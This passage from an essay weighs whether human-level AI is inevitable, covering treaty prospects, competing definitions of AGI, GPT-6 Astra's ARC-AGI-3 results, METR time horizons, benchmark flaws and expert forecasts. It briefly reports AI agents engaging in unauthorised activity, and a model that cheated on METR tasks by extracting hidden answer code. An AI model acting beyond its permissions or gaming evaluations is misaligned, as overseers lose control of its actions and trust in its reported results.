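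Human control is compatible with building human-level AI as fast as possible. Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. Three days before the meeting, his government had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Even so, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents had met three times in a year and expected to meet again in December. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Neither government appears to have made that offer.

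Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, give an idea of how hard a wider treaty would be. In November more than 120 countries met in Geneva, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and because every member had to agree, the conference only gave itself two more years to work on proposals, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). An agreement that began with two countries would not require unanimity, but it would still need the consent of the countries with the most to lose.

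Political attitudes could change quickly after a disaster. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. AI Impacts notes that much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power, although it was mainly an argument for safer reactors. In 2026 OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and this led to a few short pauses and a voluntary accord. A more harmful incident might win support for a ban on human-level AI, but it might also persuade governments that they need more capable AI to defend themselves.

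## Whether "human level" is a real threshold, and whether it has been passed

The arguments about competition and refusal assume that human-level AI is a definite thing that people either will or will not build. Some writers think there is no single human level for a machine to reach, and others think machines have already reached it. If either group is right, it makes little sense to ask whether human-level AI will arrive.

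### Whether intelligence has levels

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. If intelligence were a single quantity, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus, but nobody has found a way to do so. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could manage, but it is hopeless at most of what people do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, so his view that much the same inventions would appear if history ran again need not mean that he considers human-level AI inevitable.

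He also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything won't do any one thing especially well. Various machines can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Kelly's examples show that many pairs of minds can't be ranked, but they don't rule out ranking others. Suppose an average person scores 50 on each of three abilities. Whether a machine that scores 90, 90 and 20 is better overall depends on how much each ability matters. But a machine that scores 60, 95 and 50 at least matches the person however anyone weighs the abilities. A list of tasks, with a minimum standard for each, can therefore define a human level without a single scale of intelligence.

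Trade-offs are also less of an obstacle than Kelly suggests, because the machine only has to match an average person, who is not a specialist in most things. The machine can also use specialised programs. For example, a language model that plays mediocre chess can download a chess engine.

Under this definition, the first machine to reach the minimum on every task will be far above it on many of them, because computers surpassed people at arithmetic long ago.

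### Human intelligence and general intelligence

The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects to the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes him as saying that AGI does not exist, although human-level AI might. LeCun imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres into a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive the same information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual cortex is built for signals in which neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the picture. A simple neural network in which every input connects to every unit does not depend on that order, so it would learn equally well from the shuffled signals.

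Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail this test because they can't learn some things programs can already do, such as recovering passwords from the sound of typing or estimating someone's age from a photograph of the retina. AGI in his sense would therefore be superintelligence, and human-level AI would fall somewhere below it. He adds that this definition settles the debate over how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI. That is true, but the debate then becomes how quickly AGI in his sense would follow human-level AI, which nobody has shown.

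Neither writer gives a reason to doubt that human-level AI will arrive. But Yampolskiy shows how much the judgment that AI has reached human level depends on which tasks are counted. He suggests that the AI of 2020 was arguably smarter than any individual person when averaged over all possible problems. People never notice or care about most of those problems, and few would have said in 2020 that machines matched them at intellectual work.

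### Whether anything happens at the threshold

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that no level of capability will have sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first bomb's explosion was unmistakable, and the weapon affected the world almost immediately. People may disagree about whether a system is AGI, and businesses will need decades to make full use of it, as they did with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (what people allow it to do). They infer that people would not automatically lose control of AI at any particular level of capability.

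Most of this concerns the importance of human-level AI, not its arrival. Machines can either reach a threshold or fail to reach it, even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In the same way, people really do turn eighteen, although nothing sudden happens to them on that birthday.

Their criticism of existing definitions matters more. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply, because nobody knows how to check whether a machine really understands the world. Definitions based on test scores encourage companies to build systems that do well on the tests and poorly elsewhere. Whether a system meets a definition based on its effects depends on the world as much as on the system. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." No machine could outperform medical researchers at their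 jobs if the law did not let it run experiments on patients.

Under the charter's definition, people could therefore prevent AGI by reserving enough jobs for humans, without limiting what anyone builds. AGI could also get further away as machines improve, because tasks lose value once machines do them cheaply. Suppose that AI took over tasks that account for 60% of the value of all work, and that competition then cut their price to a quarter. Their share of the total would fall to 15/55, or 27%, so AI would no longer be doing most economically valuable work, even though it was doing as much as before. A definition that fixed the list of jobs and their values in advance would avoid this.

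### Definitions that people can test

Some definitions name roles instead of a level of intelligence. A 1997 definition quoted in METR's *AGI* covers AI usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, recommends that people stop saying "AGI" and name the milestone they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research or AI that is as adaptable as people. This is good advice for anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion, since full automation of AI research is the event that matters for that prediction. People who want to know whether human-level AI will arrive still need to define it.

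*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, turns the idea into a list. Their standard is the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from a theory that psychologists developed from decades of human intelligence tests, and they give equal weight to ten abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
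- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability contributes up to 10% of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it could not keep what it learned from one conversation to the next. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

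The total can be misleading. A system that scored zero for storing memories and full marks for everything else would get 90%, but it would be like an employee who forgot each day's work overnight. The lowest of the ten scores is therefore a better guide to whether AI has reached the human level. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Hendrycks and colleagues also consider it essential that a system works reliably outside familiar tests.

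The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and skilled forecasters, used a much stricter standard in a 2026 survey, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine that did so in every such occupation but one, and was average in that one, would not qualify. No human comes close to this standard, so it describes AI well above human level. But it is closer to what employers and governments compete for, because a machine that met it could replace almost any office worker.

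### The claim that human-level AI already exists

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, who described their argument for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They do not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. They also think an intelligent system need not work like a brain or surpass people.

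Chen and his colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers:

1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Alan Turing's imitation game tests. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans.
2. Expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries.

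They think the best models meet the first two. They do not consider the third necessary for general intelligence, because hardly any people meet it.

They answer common objections by asking whether a person with the same limitation would still count as intelligent. They compare models making things up to people having false memories, and they answer the objection that models have no bodies by citing Stephen Hawking, who did physics while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

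*Nature* later published replies. In the longer version of theirs, Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and his co-authors of weakening the definition of AGI, which originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even ones they have never seen, but nobody infers that they reason abstractly. The comparison leaves out breadth, which is half of what Chen and his colleagues rely on. Competence that also extended to tasks as different as drafting a contract and debugging a program would be much harder to dismiss.

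Quattrociocchi and colleagues have better evidence from a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The people and models often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently. Knowing when not to answer is part of most intellectual work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also note that few companies report meaningful returns from AI, but this is weaker evidence because the slow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe would explain it equally well.

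In another reply, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues treat people and language models as comparable black boxes. Engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting text, so he sees no need to explain their behaviour by intelligence. He would accept a machine as generally intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully explain what it does. This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do by the firing of neurons, people would still be intelligent. Knowing that a model learned by predicting text also doesn't tell us how it solves a particular problem. Bergen himself says that nobody understands why the models work so well.

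The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the simpler objection that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, so AI has it in one sense but not in another.

Distinguishing general intelligence from human-level AI makes the disagreement easier to settle. A person with severe amnesia can be highly intelligent but could not do most jobs, because nearly every job involves learning things and remembering them next month. Chen and his colleagues reject demands for "instant learning" as more than people ask of each other, but a new employee does have to learn over weeks. AI systems have begun to make up for their limited ability to do this by keeping notes, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new way for its model to search its earlier work. Even so, Chen and his colleagues make a plausible case that AI has general intelligence, but a much weaker one that it matches an average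 person across the whole range of intellectual work.

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the creation of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept." The company's launch materials did not make the claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned more than a year earlier that AI companies would have enormous incentives to declare some system AGI.

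The most striking evidence for Brockman's view came from ARC-AGI-3, a test by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Its small video games are played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge is little help. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test.

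If people typically finish a level in h moves and the AI takes a moves, the AI earns (h/a)² of the credit for that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes twice as many moves as people earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total, so an AI that plays as efficiently as people but never completes the last level gets at most 67%. The score counts only moves, so the AI can think for as long as it likes between them, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out.

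ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, passes on only the notes that the model writes for itself, so the rest of its reasoning is lost after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

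| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How well models do with the same minimal interface | How well a model does with its maker's own memory features |
| Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with that harness, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing that score with Astra's 99.9%. The difference in harness matters because memory features help other models too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that these features tripled Sol's scores.

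The higher figure is arguably fairer for a comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers her earlier thinking and doesn't have to start again from written notes after every move. Live Science calls the adapter inaccessible to OpenAI's rivals, but TNW reports that it uses documented features that any developer can call. It also contains no special strategies for the games, unlike the hand-built aids that *ARC-AGI-3* excludes from the official results. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness too.

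Even 62.7% might not be below the level of an average person. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The benchmark for efficiency is the median of those who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Someone who matched the benchmark in six of every ten games and completed no levels in the other four would score 60%. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the benchmark on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

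But it cost far more. The 99.9% run covered 55 games at about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI." It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Learning a small game with fixed rules and a definite end is one such skill, but most work has neither fixed rules nor a definite end. The result is therefore strong evidence that machines can learn unfamiliar tasks from a little experience, but little evidence about whether Astra could learn to run a school.

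Astra's results on office work are less impressive. OpenAI reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. These figures show that Astra still fails many tasks of the kind the charter's definition concerns. OpenAI gives no human scores, however, so the figures don't show whether Astra is worse than an average office worker.

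### How the verdict depends on the definition

| Standard | Had AI met it by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Adequate conversation on almost any topic | Yes |
| Breadth and depth, as Chen and his colleagues define them | Arguably |
| An average person's level across the range of intellectual work | Disputed, with lasting memory and independent work the main gaps |
| A well-educated adult's level on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities | Not by GPT-5, the latest model they scored |
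| Better than humans at most economically valuable work | No |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No |

By the weakest standards, human-level AI has already arrived, so it was possible, and no future law can prevent its arrival. This does not prove that it was unavoidable, since governments did not try to stop it.

Under the strongest standards, all the earlier arguments remain open. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that machines will never cope with an open-ended world, although they have to set the limit higher than they did in 2019. Competition may still favour many specialised systems over one that beats the best professionals at everything. There is also more time for a disaster, a loss of interest or a ban to interrupt progress.

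People can easily switch between standards for "human-level" AI within one argument. Someone might argue that AGI is already here, so it is too late to restrict it, and then predict the mass unemployment that only a much more capable system would cause. A treaty signed in 2027 could still keep anyone from building that system. The limits that Scher and colleagues propose, for example, would apply whether or not people call existing AI "human-level."

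## What the record of progress and the forecasts show

AI has not yet met the stricter standards for human-level AI, and people who expect it to do so soon usually cite how fast it has improved. That record is good evidence about when AI might reach a given level of ability, but weaker evidence that it will get there at all, because progress can stall.

### Time horizons

Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, and scores on an old test are not directly comparable with scores on its harder replacement. METR avoids this problem by using the time people need for a task as the measure of its difficulty. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

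METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

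p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 16 hours and β at 1, the AI would complete 80% of four-hour tasks but only 20% of 64-hour tasks. If the curve held at very high reliability, which METR has too few short tasks to check, the AI would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

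METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below give some of the results, and the last two give later measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
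| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made recent values up to 20% too high. The January estimates put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The last two figures had been 165 and 109 days with the older set of tasks, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling times by about a fifth.

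METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of 228 tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. There were also few tasks left that the best models failed.

METR released harder tasks in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures fit the earlier measurements, since growth from one hour in February 2025 to forty hours in September 2026 is 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months.

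### How far to trust the trend

When one task takes humans ten times as long as another, the increase in difficulty for AI may not always be the same. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute horizon much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive, because the best models were moving through this easier range. It does not explain the growth of about twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which was above thirty minutes.

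The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not change how fast they grow. If horizons double every four months, an error of 2.3 times would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by about five months in either direction. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, and could arise if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

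Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could not give a robust figure for the model's time horizon because the result depended too heavily on how it scored the cheating attempts.

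None of this suggests that the rise is an illusion, but it covers a narrow kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to study other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also notes that its tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, so a two-hour task is what a new employee, rather than someone familiar with the project, could do in two hours.

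### Whether benchmarks mislead

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores give little reason to believe in human-level AI. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which leading models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests those solutions were in their training data.

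Memorised answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. If the tests for all of them rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score only 84%, and a model that scored 80% could gain only about four more points without memorising answers.

SWE-bench Pro was meant to be a harder test with less risk of memorised answers. Leading models scored 23.3% at its release and 80.3% eight months later, but OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Even if models had solved none of the broken tasks at first and were later credited with all of them, their success rate on the sound tasks would still have risen from 33% (23.3 ÷ 70) to 72% (50.3 ÷ 70). This calculation doesn't account for memorisation, which could have inflated scores on the sound tasks as well.

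Landgrebe and Smith cite other evidence that tests are unreliable. When researchers removed wrong options from multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing options, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions in training. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see both as examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

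They also accept that faulty tests do not support their thesis that human-level AI is impossible, because a bad test's failure to show an ability is not evidence that the ability is absent. They add that models are still improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent memorisation. Memorised answers cannot easily explain the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, for example, which uses unfamiliar games.

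### Progress on real work

As Landgrebe and Smith say, a fixed test cannot show how well a model will cope when conditions change. Real research is a better check, because a model's training data cannot contain problems that arise after it was trained. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and researchers may have learned to give agents more suitable work, but a system that could only repeat its training data would not get these results.

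AI's time horizons on real work are also far below METR's figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI achieves an 80% success rate only on real tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. The gap looks larger because Naam chose a demanding success rate. At 50%, the horizon on OpenAI's real work is probably two or three hours, while the horizon on METR's tasks is about forty hours, or roughly fifteen times longer.

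The stability of the gap matters most. If real-work horizons were 33 times shorter but doubled just as often, they would lag by about five doublings, which is only a year and a half at the current rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. That horizon would grow from sixteen minutes to a working week in a little over two years if it doubled every 3.6 months, but in more than seven years if it doubled once a year.

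METR's November tests point to one cause. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success, works best when a computer can check the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation for METR takes much better judgment than the average person's, which is all that human-level AI requires, so failing at it is weaker evidence against human-level AI than it sounds. Scoring philosophical arguments is closer to ordinary intellectual work. Neither result measures how quickly models' judgment is improving.

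### Whether progress will stall first

AI companies have made progress by using fast-growing amounts of computing power, electricity and data, none of which can grow at that rate forever. If the largest AI data centre used one gigawatt and its electricity use doubled every year, it would use 512 gigawatts after nine years, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. Companies have already trained AI on much of the human-written text online, and people do not write new text nearly fast enough to keep up with demand.

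In his December 2025 essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen", the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued from the limits of hardware. Like Thorstad, he argued that steady gains in AI require exponentially more resources. He added that graphics chips had stopped getting much better for their price around 2018, and that chip designers had since relied on one-time improvements such as less precise arithmetic. He expected perhaps one or two more years of worthwhile scaling. His definition of AGI included physical work, so part of his pessimism concerned robots, which human-level AI does not require.

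In a 2025 survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could agree with them and still expect human-level AI to arrive by another method.

OpenAI has since released data that partly supports the sceptics. The data track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity of OpenAI's models after pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that it had little text to test on.

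If the flat stretch is real, AI kept improving while pretraining stalled. METR's time horizon for GPT-5 is about 60 times its horizon for GPT-4. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, especially from teaching models to reason at length before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The one or two years in Dettmers's prediction are not quite over, so it has not been proven wrong, but METR's November figures showed no sign of a slowdown.

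Physical limits would prevent human-level AI only if they permanently stopped progress below the human level. The human brain runs on about twenty watts, so no law of physics requires human-level intelligence to use a large amount of power. Limits on today's chips and methods could still delay human-level AI by decades, but Chalmers's first premise allows for that.

### How ten probabilities became 0.4%

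Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made one of the most detailed arguments for a long delay in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. "Transformative AGI" means AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to be under $25 an hour. They listed ten things that would have to happen first and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

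| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Make AI learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Run it for under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Produce enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% |

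Multiplying the probabilities of the ten steps gives 0.4%, even though none of the steps looks hopeless and their geometric mean is about 58%. For the product to reach 10%, the geometric mean would have to be 79%.

The lowest figure, 16%, comes from the cost of computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, near the top of the range that Shulman and Bostrom collected. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵, so an AI that needed 10²⁰ would need 100,000 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, it would cost $200,000 an hour. An AI that needed only 10¹⁶ could run on ten chips for $20 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not put the figure close to zero because they accepted that the true requirement might be thousands of times higher or lower than their estimate for the brain.

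Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but people can easily estimate them too low. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Before anyone knows which is true, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five together gives about 3%. The correct answer is almost 30%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Once the first step has succeeded, AI is probably easy to build, so the chance that the second succeeds rises to 82%.

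Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this mistake and believed they had avoided it. For example, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. They also expected progress towards AGI to make war and regulation more likely, which lowers their overall probability. It is hard to check whether they adjusted the numbers enough, because nobody has seen a world in which the first five steps have succeeded.

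Their result also concerns something much harder to achieve than human-level AI, since they wrote that even an expensive superhuman AGI would not count. Human-level AI does not need robots, and its first version could be slow to train and cost far more than $25 an hour. Multiplying only their probabilities for developing the algorithms and avoiding the five kinds of derailment gives about 23% by 2043. This is rough because they chose the later figures assuming that the steps omitted here had succeeded. They agreed that AGI is possible and likely, and they expected transformative AGI to have much better odds after 2043.

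### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make predictions. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

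| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | The same | If before 2100, median 2047 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
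| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "General" AI, which also has to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo (November 2026) | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |

The wording of the question strongly affected the forecasts in the AI Impacts survey. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, yet respondents put the second event 69 years after the first. They also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their dates therefore come close to forecasts of conditional inevitability, because they exclude disasters and do not reflect how likely the researchers thought those disasters were.

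The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask its panel to set disasters aside, so its 80% forecast is more relevant to whether AGI is inevitable in practice. The forecast leaves a 20% chance that most panelists won't agree AGI exists before 2100. That 20% includes the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100, or exists by then without most panelists agreeing that it does. Even so, a panel that sees a 20% chance of recognising nothing as AGI for more than seventy years hardly believes AGI is inevitable. The median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, so the two figures together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

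Recent forecasts have been both too low and too high. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, gave 24 hours as her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. A month later METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she responded with *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Astra's reported horizon of a working week is near the top of her range, though METR had changed the tasks by then. According to Naam, *AI 2027* overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that AI could do.

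The most worried forecasters have shortened their timelines. Kokotajlo said the intelligence explosion seems to be coming "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Much of the change followed a single METR report, which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with AI itself responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic had redacted the most important data, so several forecasters changed their minds at the same time based on evidence that almost no outsider could check. Mother Jones adds that even in the AI safety community, most people do not consider disaster in the next year inevitable.

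A forecaster can give an early median date for human-level AI and still think there is a large chance that it never arrives. In the earlier model of delay and prevention, suppose one forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 3.5% chance of arriving each year and that nobody will ever abandon the work. Another thinks that each year there is a 5% chance it arrives and a 3% chance that people abandon the work for good. Both put the median about 19 years away, but the first is certain that human-level AI will eventually arrive, while the second thinks there is a 37.5% chance that it never will.

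## How desirability and inevitability bear on each other

A forecast that human-level AI will probably arrive does not settle whether people should welcome it. Yet some argue that its merits no longer matter because it is coming, and others that it would be so disastrous that somebody will surely stop it. To judge these arguments, it helps to know what people hope and fear from a singularity.

### Hopes and fears

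In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He feared that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could copy themselves, so a single accident or attack might spread out of control. Nuclear weapons require rare materials, but with these technologies knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction. Joy considered defences, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, but thought they would be at least as dangerous as the threats. He thought the only realistic option was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

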